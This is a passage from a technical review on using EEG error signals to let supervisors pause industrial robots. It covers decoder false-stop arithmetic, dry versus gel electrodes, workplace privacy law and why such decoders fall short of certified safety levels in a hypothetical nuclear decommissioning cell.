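Lopes-Dias and colleagues tried 41 decoder thresholds for each person and chose the one with the highest product of sensitivity and specificity. That method doesn't account for how rare errors are, so it suits an experiment better than a factory. If the decoder's live sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 86.8% held for each action of the example robot, the system would detect 20 errors, miss 9 and cause 376 false stops.

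The stricter decoder from the competition would detect 17 errors, miss 12 and cause about 48 false stops, so roughly one stop in four would follow a real error. This is the best of these results, but the false-stop figure is extrapolated from two false alarms by a decoder that worked with one person. Two alarms are statistically compatible with anything from about 6 to 170 false stops a shift. The competition also ignored detections between movements, but those detections would stop a real robot too.

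### When the supervisor is busy or bored

*Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior* (John, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the blasting-robot experiment, which tested how mental arithmetic affects the ErrP. The 24 participants used both hands to move the arm towards one of four targets. As they moved it, they solved an arithmetic problem whose answer identified the next trial's target. Easy problems used single-digit numbers, and hard ones used three-digit numbers and required carrying or borrowing. In 33% of trials, the arm hit an invisible obstacle three-fifths of the way to the target and stopped.

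Both main peaks of the brain's response to these stops shrank as the sums got harder. John and colleagues interpret this as reduced awareness of the error, but people could hardly have failed to notice that the arm was stuck and the screen had turned black. For a robot's designer, it would be more worrying if a busy supervisor could notice a mistake and still produce a signal too weak to detect.

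Part of the effect also has a physical explanation. People pushed less hard and moved more slowly during difficult sums, which would have made the stop less abrupt. Across participants and difficulty levels, stronger pushes were correlated with larger negative peaks (0.64) and larger positive peaks (0.79). The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of mental effort from that of a gentler stop.

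Even a moderate loss of signal can make the system miss many more errors. In the bell-curve model, if the threshold and the noise stayed the same, halving the average difference between error and correct scores would cut sensitivity from 80% to 50%, while the rate of false stops would not change.

Boredom seems to have a similar effect. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment by Fuji and Natsume in which people guided an autonomous robot through a large simulated maze. The robot consulted them at junctions, but the researchers had programmed it to change direction unexpectedly in 30% of trials. Some participants became bored in the second half, when their ErrPs shrank and the usual rise in theta power weakened. Because these changes came late in the session, tiredness or getting used to the robot's behaviour could also explain them.

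A supervisor who doesn't register an error, even unconsciously, produces no ErrP. In Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues' vigilance experiment, people missed as many as 76% of rare events by the end. If a supervisor missed that share of the 29 errors in the example shift, she could report about seven with a button. A decoder that recognised 80% of the errors she noticed would report five or six of them, and would flag any others only by chance.

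The button and the brain signal therefore tend to fail at the same times. An EEG cap can help when a supervisor sees a mistake but can't reach the button, though not when the supervisor has stopped watching.

It may be possible to predict when the signal will be weak. John and colleagues trained EEGNet to estimate the size of both peaks from the two seconds of EEG before the robot stopped, and they report that it did so well on trials held back from the same experiment. If the estimate suggested that the ErrP would be unreliable, a controller could slow the robot or ask for a button press before a risky step. The researchers made these predictions after the sessions, so they have not shown that the warning would prevent an accident.

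### Adding other evidence

A single detection is weak evidence when errors are rare, so researchers have proposed combining it with more brain signals or other sensors. The table shows how several rules would perform in the same shift, with 1% of actions wrong. The EEG decoder has 80% sensitivity and specificity, and a hypothetical camera system has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The calculation assumes that each source of evidence errs independently of the others.

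| Robot stops after | Errors detected | Errors missed | False stops | Stops that follow a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One EEG detection | 23 | 6 | 570 | 4% |
| Two EEG detections | 18 | 10 | 114 | 14% |
| Three EEG detections | 15 | 14 | 23 | 39% |
| A camera detection | 23 | 6 | 143 | 14% |
| EEG and camera detections together | 18 | 10 | 29 | 39% |
| Either an EEG or a camera detection | 28 | 1 | 684 | 4% |

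Requiring repeated detections greatly reduces false stops, but only if each detection provides new evidence. Lopes-Dias and colleagues required two detections in a row, but their consecutive windows shared 96% of their EEG data, far from the independence assumed in the table.

A second reaction from the supervisor would provide better evidence. The robot could make a small, visible change after the first detection and check how she responds. In the Baxter experiment, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the first error signal to more than 0.8 for the signal that followed when the robot abandoned a correct choice. Checking for a second reaction would take most of another second, during which the arm would have to slow down or wait. The second signal can also be ambiguous. Some of Lopes-Dias and colleagues' participants had a later cluster of detections, which may have been second ErrPs or just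 responses to the robot moving again.

Robot sensors can supply evidence that does not depend on the supervisor's attention. If both the camera and the EEG must detect an error before the robot stops, false stops fall from 143 with the camera alone to 29, but the system misses about five more errors. It also misses every mistake that only the supervisor can see, and catching those is much of the reason for having her there.

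Stopping after either signal preserves her contribution but causes 684 false stops. ErrPs complemented the navigation sensors in this way in the simulated wheelchair study that Achanccaray and colleagues review. A robot that seldom met hidden obstacles would often recalculate its route unnecessarily. A controller could make this less frequent by requiring strong EEG evidence when no other signal supports a stop, and accepting weaker EEG evidence when the camera is also uncertain.

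Muscle signals have helped more than any other addition so far, but mainly because they let people correct the robot with deliberate gestures, as in the drilling experiment. A worker who can gesture could probably also press a button in her glove.

Eye tracking could show whether the supervisor was looking at the robot when a detection occurred. Suppose she looks at it during half of its actions and can notice errors only then. Ignoring detections at other times would halve the false stops to 285. But still only 4% of the remaining stops would follow a real error, because looking at the robot does not make the decoder more accurate. The eye tracker would be more useful for detecting when she is looking away, so that the robot could delay risky actions until she looks back.

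Facial expressions can be used to detect a reaction without an EEG cap. In the case study in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), people began to react, on average, almost exactly when an error became perceptible. But the algorithm took about six seconds to detect the error, far too long to stop a moving arm. People made similar faces when the robot succeeded and when it failed, so using expressions may also cause false alarms.

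The remaining option is to accept the false alarms and make them less disruptive. If the example robot slowed down after each of its 593 EEG detections and lost one second each time, it would lose about 10 minutes a shift. If it stopped for eight seconds each time, it would lose 79 minutes. Because 4% of the alarms are real, slowing down is worthwhile on average if it prevents at least 25 times as much harm after a real error as a needless slowdown causes.

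Slowing the robot could also give the supervisor time to use her hands. Suppose an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second starts to go wrong 30 centimetres from a clamp, which it would hit after 1.2 seconds. If a decoder with an 800-millisecond window cut the arm's speed to 50 millimetres per second, it would delay the impact by about 1.5 seconds, ignoring braking time. A supervisor with her hand on the stop button would already have stopped the arm, but one who was holding a part could use the extra time to put it down and reach for the button.

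## What does the system ask of the people who wear it?

An operator who wears a gel EEG cap spends about 40 minutes of her shift fitting it and cleaning up afterwards. Dry electrodes cut this time by about half or more, but they record less reliably, and some people find them uncomfortable within an hour. Devices worn in or around the ear are easier to wear all day, but they sit far from the top of the head, where the error-related potential (ErrP) is strongest. All of these devices also collect information about the operator's attention and tiredness that her employer might want to use.

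### Fitting and cleaning

In a gel cap, conductive paste fills the gap between each electrode and the scalp, and someone usually has to work it through the hair at every position. Most dry electrodes touch the skin directly, often with small pins that reach between the hairs. Semi-dry electrodes release a little salt solution from a built-in reservoir, which avoids most of the mess. However, Yu and colleagues point out that uneven pressure made early designs leak too soon.

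*Benchmarking the utility of dry-electrode electroencephalography for clinical trials* (Paillard, Bomatter and colleagues, 2025) compared a gel system with three dry headsets on 32 healthy volunteers. Technicians at a clinical testing site, all experienced with gel EEG, did the fitting and cleaning.

| System | Set-up (minutes) | Clean-up (minutes) | Comfort (0–10, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
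| Gel | 23.6 | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| Dry, DSI-24 | 11.0 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Dry, Quick-20r | 17.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Dry, zEEG | 15.5 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The gel system takes up 8% of an eight-hour shift at these speeds. It also had 11 extra electrodes, which exaggerates its disadvantage.

Preparation times vary widely between studies, partly because some use more electrodes or require better contact. In *Dry EEG in Sports Sciences*, gel electrodes took 39 minutes to prepare and dry electrodes took 13, while in *Comparison between a wireless dry electrode EEG system* they took 6.4 and 4.0 minutes. In *Quantitative assessment of signal quality and usability of EEG and EMG recordings*, however, gel electrodes were the quickest to prepare, but they took the longest overall once the researchers counted washing and drying the hair.

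An operator who takes her cap off at lunch has to refit it, though the second fitting may go faster. In *The Arch Electrode*, a cap with arch-shaped dry electrodes took 15 minutes to fit the first time and 6 the second.

Smaller devices avoid most of this work. *Exploring Flow in Real-World Knowledge Work Using Discreet cEEGrid Sensors* (2025) used a flexible strip of electrodes that sticks to the skin around the ear. The strip took about five minutes to apply, and an adhesive sticker enclosed the gel, so nobody had to wash their hair. The headband in *Design and validation of a modular smart headband with embroidered electrodes* needs no skin preparation because its fabric electrodes rest on the forehead and temples, where there is little hair.

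### Checking contact and calibrating

Once the electrodes are in place, someone has to check their impedance, which measures how strongly the contact with the skin resists a current. *Quantitative assessment of signal quality and usability of EEG and EMG recordings* set a target of under 20 kilohms for gel electrodes and 400 for dry ones. Nearby machinery and moving cables disturb the signal more easily when impedance is high.

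Electrode contact changes during the day. *Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype* explains that gel gradually dries out and conducts less well, so a cap that passes the impedance check in the morning may fail it by noon. The system should therefore keep measuring impedance while the operator works. If an electrode comes loose, the robot must not treat the absence of an ErrP as approval.

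Calibration can take longer than fitting the cap. Before their live robot-training experiment, Vukelić and colleagues recorded each person's reactions to 400 robot movements, half of them wrong. The first Baxter experiment ran 50 trials in nine minutes, and at that pace 400 would take 72 minutes. Decoders that reuse other people's recordings need fewer examples from each new wearer. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* warns that frequent recalibration may limit the use of workload decoders in real operations.

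### What the quicker sensors lose

Vukelić and colleagues also compared gel and dry electrodes for detecting error signals. Nine people wore a gel cap and seven wore a dry headset while they watched a simulated robot arm make 500 movements, a fifth of them wrong. EEGNet reached an average AUC of 0.91 with gel and 0.84 with dry electrodes, and its results varied more with the dry headset. The gel score stayed at 0.91 when the researchers used only 16 of the cap's 64 electrodes, so the gap is not explained by the dry headset having only 20. Differences between the two small groups of people might explain some of the gap.

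The wearer would notice the difference in accuracy. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the gel cap's AUC of 0.91 corresponds to sensitivity and specificity of about 83% at a balanced threshold, and the dry headset's 0.84 corresponds to about 76%. In the example shift, with 1% of the robot's actions wrong, the gel cap would cause about 490 false stops and the dry headset about 700.

Dry electrodes work better for some signals than for others. In 2019, *The Dry Revolution* concluded that all three types it tested matched the quality of wet electrodes. Paillard and colleagues found that this held for rhythms between 6 and 12.5 cycles per second, which include most of the alpha band used to estimate workload. Below 6 cycles per second, dry-electrode measurements taken from the same person a week apart agreed poorly. ErrPs consist largely of slow waves, so this is a concern for error detection.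 However, all the systems distinguished rare tones from common ones about equally well at the peak of the P300, with AUCs near 0.70. Evidently, a strong response at a known time can be detected despite the extra noise, at least in someone sitting still.

Devices inside the ear lose more of the signal. *Signal-specific performance of in-ear EEG* (Frei, Mainar and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of earbuds on 19 adults while they also wore a 32-electrode cap. The earbuds picked up the rise in alpha power when people closed their eyes. They did not reliably pick up the brain's response to a tone, even when the researchers averaged the responses to as many as 200 tones. They would therefore be a poor choice for stopping a robot. The earbuds had a standard shape and only one recording channel, so a custom-fitted device with more electrodes might do better.

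Ear-worn devices look more promising for detecting tiredness. Yu and colleagues describe dry earpieces that detected drowsiness with about 93% accuracy, even in people whose recordings were not used to train the decoder. According to *In-ear electroencephalography*, such devices mainly record from areas near the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. A headband across the forehead and temples also misses the top of the head. An employer might therefore need a cap for error detection but only an earpiece for fatigue.

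### Blinks, footsteps and hard hats

A blink can produce more than 100 microvolts at the forehead, several times the size of an ErrP. Other disturbances differ in speed and location, and the remedy for each depends on both.

| Source | Effect on the recording | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Blinks | A large, slow wave, strongest at the forehead | Recording near the eye and subtracting the blink |
| Jaw and neck muscles | Mostly fast noise at the temples and the back of the head | Filtering out high frequencies |
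| Walking | A jolt with every step | Light electrodes that fit firmly |
| Sweat | Slow drift, and sometimes an electrical bridge between neighbouring electrodes | Filtering out very low frequencies, and a cooler cap |
| Swinging cables | A burst of noise when a cable moves or pulls | Short cables and an amplifier on the head |
| Helmet or headset | Electrodes that shift, press too hard or lose contact | Electrodes built into the helmet |

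Walking is particularly hard to filter out because people take about two steps a second, which falls within the range of 1 to 10 cycles per second that Vukelić and colleagues' decoder used. A filter that removed the footsteps would also remove part of the ErrP.

Volunteers can help by keeping still. Vukelić and colleagues asked theirs to try to save blinking and teeth grinding for the breaks. No worker could do that through a whole shift. Paillard and colleagues had people move deliberately, and found that jaw clenching and full head movements disturbed the dry headsets more than the gel cap.

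Researchers often discard the worst stretches of a recording. *Validation of Soft Multipin Dry EEG Electrodes* reports rejecting 10.5% of the data from dry electrodes and 3.9% from gel electrodes. At those rates, the system could not judge about 300 of the example robot's 2,880 actions with dry electrodes, or about 110 with gel. The losses would probably be greater for a wearer who was lifting parts.

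Software can also repair a recording. One method, artifact subspace reconstruction, uses a short period of rest to model a person's clean EEG. When a later stretch departs too far from that model, the software replaces the abnormal part with an estimate of the clean signal.

### From the cockpit to a full day

In *Monitoring Pilot's Mental Workload Using ERPs and Spectral Power*, Dehais, Duprès and colleagues (2019) describe an early test of this method under hard conditions, in a light aircraft. They fitted each of 22 pilots with six dry electrodes and analysed the data from 18. Each pilot watched an instructor fly the first circuit of the airfield, then flew the second. Tones played through the headset throughout, and the rarer tone produced a smaller P300 on average when the pilot was flying and had less attention to spare.

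The researchers then tried to tell the two circuits apart from short stretches of EEG. The decoder was right 50.4% of the time when it used the brain's response to one tone, no better than guessing, and 70.8% of the time when it used the strength of brain rhythms over two seconds. Dehais and colleagues explain that a single jolt can ruin a waveform, whereas averaging over a longer stretch reduces the jolt's effect. The same weakness would affect an ErrP decoder, which also relies on the shape of a brief response.

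The 70.8% may overstate how well the system measured workload, because the decoder may partly have detected movement or the passage of time. Every pilot watched first and flew second, and only flying required constant use of the hands and feet. The most informative frequencies were also between 1 and 4 cycles per second, where movement interferes most. Dehais and colleagues conclude that dry electrodes need better hardware and must be more comfortable before pilots can use them routinely.

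Later studies have recorded for much longer. *Exploring Flow in Real-World Knowledge Work Using Discreet cEEGrid Sensors* collected almost 200 hours of EEG from people doing their office work, using a recorder that could run for more than 12 hours on one charge.

In *Around the Clock*, Scanlon, Winneke and colleagues (2026) had ten members of their own research group wear an eight-electrode adhesive patch on one side of the face for 21 to 24 hours. The patch recorded brain signals while the wearers did tasks in the afternoon, slept at home, and repeated the tasks the next morning. Brain responses to rare tones and pictures were not significantly weaker on the second day.

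One participant's EEG data were unusable, probably because of a damaged connector. Electrodes near the eyebrow and on the chin often had poor contact, which the researchers attributed to facial movement and hair. There were too few electrodes for software to reconstruct a lost channel from its neighbours. Participants had to skip showers to protect the amplifier.

The patch has not yet been shown to work for a robot's controller, which gets only one response from someone who may be moving. In one analysis, Scanlon and colleagues had to average about 150 good responses before the signal was twice as large as the noise, and participants sat still during the tasks.

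In fields where supervision is the job, most evidence still comes from simulators. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* reports this for EEG research on pilots. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* found four studies with data from real shifts or realistic operations, but no model for predicting vigilance that had been validated on live operational data. In construction, *Mental Fatigue Detection of Crane Operators Based on Electroencephalogram Signals* recorded 12 people in an actual building, but only for about an hour at a time.

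### People whose signals are hard to decode

Decoders work much better for some people than for others, partly because of how well the sensor fits. Paillard and colleagues tested a mainly white group and caution that hairstyle and hair thickness may affect the devices' performance. Ear-worn sensors depend on ear shape, according to *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, and facial hair can spoil an adhesive patch's contact with the skin.

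An employer who gave jobs to the people with the clearest signals might therefore exclude workers because of their hair or the shape of their ears. Since hair type differs between ethnic groups, such a policy could amount to racial discrimination even if nobody intended it.

A short test could not reliably sort people by how well a decoder works for them. The brace competition's winning decoder caught 12 of 20 errors live, a result compatible with a true sensitivity from about 36% to 81%. Measuring a sensitivity near 60% to within ten percentage points would take more than 90 errors, and the test would have to run on a different day from calibration to account for drift.

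Designing the work so that it does not depend on the decoder would be fairer and safer. Everyone at the station would have a stop button, and the robot would weight each person's EEG according to how well the decoder had performed for them. Someone whose signals can't be decoded could then do the same job without a cap.

### Comfort over a shift

Dry electrodes are faster to set up than gel ones but often less comfortable. In Paillard and colleagues' study, one dry headset scored close to the gel cap for comfort, and the other two scored well below it. Comfort also declined during the session. *Multi-Center Evaluation of Gel-Based and Dry Multipin EEG Caps* reports a needle-like sensation where dry electrodes touched the scalp. In *The Arch Electrode*, discomfort with a pin cap rose from 3.1 to 4.5 within an hour but barely changed with gel.

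Other studies found the opposite. Wearers in *Comparison between a wireless dry electrode EEG system* preferred the dry headset after 30 and 60 minutes, and those in *Dry EEG in Sports Sciences* rated both caps as more comfortable after 80 minutes than at the start. The design of the electrode evidently matters more than whether it is dry. All of these sessions lasted less than a quarter of a shift. A hard hat worn over the headset would also press the pins further into the scalp.

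The face patch received the best long-term ratings, averaging 4.8 out of 5 over nearly 24 hours. Its raters belonged to the group that was developing it, so workers with no stake in its success might rate it lower.

Acceptance also depends on the people who handle the equipment. At the end of Paillard and colleagues' study, the 11 technicians ranked dry headsets at both the top and the bottom, although the headsets saved time. Laboratory ratings are weak evidence of whether workers would accept brain monitoring, since a volunteer who dislikes the cap can take it off and leave.

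### What an employer could learn

*A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* describes a study in which shift workers in the paper industry wore portable EEG recorders on the job. The recordings showed that 20% slept during the night shift. The data gave sleep researchers evidence about the effects of night work, but a manager could have used the same data to identify and discipline the workers who slept.

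A system for supervising robots would produce similar information as a by-product. A log of missing P300s would show which messages an operator had failed to take in. If the robot made an obvious mistake and the decoder detected no ErrP in her EEG, a manager might conclude she had not been watching, even though the decoder could have missed the signal.

The operator is also in a weak position to refuse. Her employer sets her shifts, pay and contract, and the only work on offer may be at a station that requires a cap. Even without a direct threat, she may worry that refusing will make her look as if she has something to hide.

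### The law on brain data at work

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property against theft or fraud.

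How the ban applies depends on what the decoder infers. Recital 18, which helps to interpret the act, lists surprise as an emotion. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, so fatigue monitoring for safety falls outside the ban. A robot that responds to fear, like the one Borboni and colleagues built, would need the safety exception. ErrPs and workload are harder to classify. Noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion, but marketing a decoder as a detector of "surprise" would raise the question of whether it infers one.

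Systems not covered by the ban may still count as high-risk. The act classifies permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, along with AI that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks based on personal traits. Assigning tasks according to how well a person's brain signals can be decoded could count as allocating them by personal traits. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, though these duties do not apply yet.

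EEG linked to a named worker is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although the regulation doesn't mention brain data. If the EEG reveals something about the worker's physical or mental health, it is also health data, which has stronger protection. Doctors use EEG to diagnose epilepsy, so an employer could not safely assume that raw recordings reveal nothing medical. The regulation also requires employers to collect data for a specific purpose and to collect no more than that purpose requires.

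Consent is a weak legal basis in this setting. The GDPR requires it to be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board considers this unlikely between an employee and her employer. A company would normally have to rely on another ground, such as a legal duty to protect workers' health, and show that the monitoring is necessary for it.

Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but these laws protect consumers more than workers. Colorado did so in 2024, and Connecticut's amendment took effect in July 2026. Both laws exclude people acting in an employment context. California's privacy law covers employees and has treated neural data as sensitive since 2025. It mainly gives people the right to see and delete their data and to limit some uses, and it generally does not require consent in advance.

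UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It is not legally binding, so its effect depends on what governments do with it.

### Safety monitoring and its safeguards

The argument for monitoring is strongest in jobs where a lapse can be fatal. *Analysis of Relation between Brainwave Activity and Reaction Time of Short-Haul Pilots* cites surveys that identified fatigue as a probable cause of 21 to 23% of major aviation accidents, and another in which more than 70% of corporate pilots reported brief episodes of sleep in flight. People are poor judges of their own tiredness, and a warning could protect colleagues and passengers as well as the wearer.

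These figures show that fatigue is dangerous, but they don't show that an EEG device would prevent the accidents. An employer can also reduce fatigue with shorter shifts, more breaks or an extra operator, without collecting brain data. Workers may reasonably object that monitoring makes them responsible for exhaustion caused by the roster. They might also hide their tiredness, for instance by drinking more coffee before the shift, if an alarm could cost them pay.

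Less intrusive sensors are another option, though they may work less well. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes a study of people working with construction machines, in which EEG alone classified workload with 72% accuracy. A pulse sensor and a skin-conductance sensor were each 60% accurate. Combining all three raised accuracy to 86%, but this meant collecting more data about the worker.

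Processing the EEG on the headset or beside the robot would limit what data leaves the workstation. The controller needs only a score or a yes-or-no signal to slow an arm. The system could also stop recording during breaks, when there is no robot to supervise.

Deleting the raw EEG immediately after use would prevent anyone from searching it later for signs of illness. But engineers need recordings to recalibrate the decoder and investigate accidents. A compromise would be to overwrite the data every few minutes and save a short section only after an accident. Someone outside the worker's chain of management would control the saved section.

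Neither measure stops a manager from counting alarms. A written rule, preferably in an agreement with the workers' representatives, would have to keep the decoder's output out of appraisals, pay and discipline. The software could support the rule by storing totals for the whole station rather than for each person, although this offers little protection if only one operator works there. The same agreement could guarantee that anyone who declines the cap can use the stop button instead and keep the same job and pay.

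## What would use at a hazardous site require?

At a hazardous site, an EEG decoder could provide an extra warning alongside a certified stop but could not replace the stop. A decoder that misses one error in five fails more than twice as often as the lowest grade of certified protection allows. The site would therefore have to be acceptably safe with the decoder switched off, and its engineers would have to test the decoder in stages before letting it affect the robot.

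In Oklahoma State University's announcement, Manjunatha gives nuclear decommissioning as an example of work too unpredictable to leave entirely to a robot. In this hypothetical example, a remote arm cuts pipework in a nuclear plant that is being dismantled. It works in a sealed concrete cell where radiation keeps people out, while a supervisor watches on screens in a control room. The arm chooses the next pipe from a plan, moves a saw to it, cuts it and lowers the piece into a drum. It performs 60 actions an hour and gets one in 100 wrong.

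### The one job for the brain signal

The cell would already have protections against its main hazards.

| Hazard | Existing protection |
|---|---|
| Someone is in the cell when the arm moves | A shielded door with a switch that stops the arm if the door opens |
| The saw opens a pipe that still holds radioactive liquid | Workers isolate and drain the pipes beforehand and check that they are empty |
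| Cutting spreads radioactive dust | The sealed cell and its filtered ventilation |
| The arm hits a tank or a wall | Limits on the arm's position, speed and force |
| A cut piece falls | A gripper that stays closed if the power fails |
| Something unexpected happens | An emergency stop button on the supervisor's desk |

The automatic protections could all miss a mistake that a person would recognise. For example, two similar pipes may run side by side, and the drawings may be decades old. If the arm heads for the wrong pipe, its position, speed and force can all stay within their limits.

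The brain signal would be used only to pause the arm before a cut. If the supervisor notices that the arm is approaching the wrong pipe, the signal would make the arm hold the saw short of the metal and prompt her to confirm the target. Once the blade is in the pipe, she would still have the button, but the controller should ignore the decoder, because stopping halfway could jam the saw or leave a heavy piece hanging.

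Having the arm stop short of every pipe and wait for a key press would be simpler and would catch many of the same mistakes. At about one action a minute, this would add little delay, but an operator who confirms hundreds of cuts may start pressing the key out of habit. The decoder might then catch a mistake that she notices just after pressing, since her own slips should produce a clearer error-related potential (ErrP) than the arm's mistakes.

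### What the safety rules allow

European Union law and standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would normally apply to an industrial arm in Europe, but neither fully covers this cell. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the ISO 10218 standard for industrial robots, excludes hazards from nuclear environments, radiation and radioactive loads. It also excludes underwater and space robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes machinery in nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. The plant's operator would need to justify the arm to the nuclear regulator separately, but these rules are a sensible starting point because they define what a stop has to do.

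ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (2015), requires that a single human action on a hand-operated device trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times, override every other function and stay in force until someone resets it. An ErrP does not meet these requirements, because the supervisor does not choose to produce it and the decoder is unavailable whenever she takes off the cap. Where a hazard is involved, the Machinery Regulation also requires a control device to work only through a deliberate action.

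Even a certified emergency stop counts only as a backup. Both documents forbid manufacturers from using one as a substitute for other safeguards.

A protective stop usually has to be more reliable than an emergency stop, though it may seem a better fit because a sensor such as a door switch can trigger it without any deliberate action. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default levels from the second part of ISO 10218, which covers complete robot installations. An emergency stop needs performance level c or safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and a protective stop needs performance level d or SIL 2. Performance levels come from ISO 13849, which grades safety-related controls from a (lowest) to e. SILs come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and run from 1 (lowest) to 4. A designer can depart from the defaults after a more thorough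 risk assessment, but a lower level would be hard to justify in a radioactive cell.

The Machinery Regulation also poses a more basic problem for the supervisor's job, because it requires manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". An EEG cap would not meet this requirement, since it helps only while the supervisor is concentrating. Shorter periods of watching, or a robot arm that announces which pipe it will cut next, would come closer.

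### One miss in five against one in ten

IEC 61508 measures a protection's reliability differently depending on how often it has to act. Each time it has to act is called a demand. Intertek (2026) gives the limits, shown here for the two lowest levels.

| Level | Rarely used protection: failures per demand | Frequently used protection: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 100,000 |
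| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose the decoder misses one in five of the errors that the supervisor notices, as in the earlier examples. SIL 1 requires a rarely used protection to fail on fewer than one demand in ten, so the decoder fails more than twice as often as permitted. If the supervisor notices only 90% of the arm's errors, the supervisor and decoder together miss 28% of them.

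If every mistake by the arm counted as a demand, the decoder would be used too often to qualify for this more lenient measure. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, describes rare use as at most one demand a year, and the example arm would make about 1,200 mistakes in 2,000 working hours. The decoder would then have to meet the limit for frequent use, which at SIL 1 is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. It would miss about 12,000 mistakes in that time.

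Most of those mistakes would be harmless, and only the dangerous ones should count, but the decoder would still fall short. To meet the hourly limit, fewer than one mistake in 12,000 could be dangerous. The arm would then make a dangerous mistake less than once in ten years, so the protection would again be classed as rarely used, and the decoder would still miss one dangerous mistake in five.

The comparison also understates the risk, because it leaves out failures of the electrodes, the link and the arm's brakes. A lower miss rate would not be enough to earn a SIL, because certification also depends on how the manufacturer designs and checks the system.

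The decoder may therefore warn the supervisor or hold the arm before a cut, as long as the cell is acceptably safe without it. It must not start the arm or cancel a stop. The arm also must not move faster because the supervisor is wearing the cap, since people's safety would then depend on the decoder, which would be acting as an uncertified safety function.

If a manufacturer did present the decoder as a safety function, the European Union's Machinery Regulation would add further requirements. An independent body must be involved in assessing the conformity of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This rule would probably cover a decoder that keeps adapting to its wearer. It is less clear whether it would cover one that engineers freeze before installation. The regulation also forbids changes during learning that could create a hazard, which would restrict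 recalibration at work.

For self-evolving systems, it also requires a year's record of safety-related decisions. A site that overwrote EEG data after a few minutes to protect workers' privacy would have to show that the remaining records were sufficient.

The law on AI in machinery changed in 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the EU's AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add the act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules. These additions should apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

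### When the EEG fails

The decoder needs three outputs: "error seen", "no error seen" and "unavailable". Without "unavailable", a loose electrode could register as "no error seen". "No error seen" is not approval even when the equipment is working, so it should never start a cut or end a pause.

The Machinery Regulation requires that a lost connection or power failure not create a hazard. The arm must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or fail to carry out a stop command it has already received. An added EEG system must not interfere with these safeguards.

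In the example cell, the decoder could send the controller a numbered, timestamped status message ten times a second. After three missing messages, or any message marked "unavailable", the controller would alert the supervisor that the EEG warning was off. If the saw was already cutting, the arm would finish the cut under its normal protections. Before the next cut, it would wait for her to confirm by hand that she was ready to continue without EEG.

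| Failure | How the system detects it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| An electrode fails | Its impedance rises, or its signal goes flat | The decoder stays unavailable until someone repairs the contact and tests it |
| The link drops | Status messages stop | The controller discards old messages when the link returns |
| The supervisor leaves | A sensor in her chair detects it, and the cap may lose contact | The arm finishes any cut, lowers the piece and waits for someone to take over by hand |
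| The decoder receives unfamiliar data | The EEG differs too much from the calibration recordings | The decoder stays unavailable until the wearer passes a short test |

The chair sensor matters because someone could leave the room with a wireless cap still on her head, producing perfectly normal EEG.

Unfamiliar data is the hardest of these failures to detect. Checking each feature separately could flag many normal recordings. The first Baxter decoder used 199 features. If these varied independently along bell curves, about 42% of normal recordings would have at least one feature more than three standard deviations from its calibration average. A better check would combine the features into a single distance from the calibration data and set the limit using recordings from other days. It could still miss a decoder failure if the EEG looked normal.

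A test at the start of each shift would help, but it would reliably catch only large failures. Suppose the supervisor watches 20 simulated mistakes and the decoder has to recognise at least 12. A decoder with 80% sensitivity would fail this test about 1% of the time. If its sensitivity had fallen to 60%, it would still pass about 60% of the time.

### Remote handling at nuclear sites

Britain's Sellafield site already uses remotely operated robots for nuclear clean-up. *RROBO world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean-up* describes a robot that engineers inserted into two existing gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material. After months of design and off-site testing, the engineers operated it remotely to complete a series of precise tasks without breaking containment. The trial supports remote handling at a nuclear site but does not test an autonomous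 arm or a brain signal.

British regulators have also examined AI in nuclear plants through regulatory sandboxes, in which they work through proposed uses with companies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran the first project with the Environment Agency. One of the project's two examples was a robotically operated glovebox, according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023). The two regulators' final report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, includes a mock safety, security and environment case. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes them as finding "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI.

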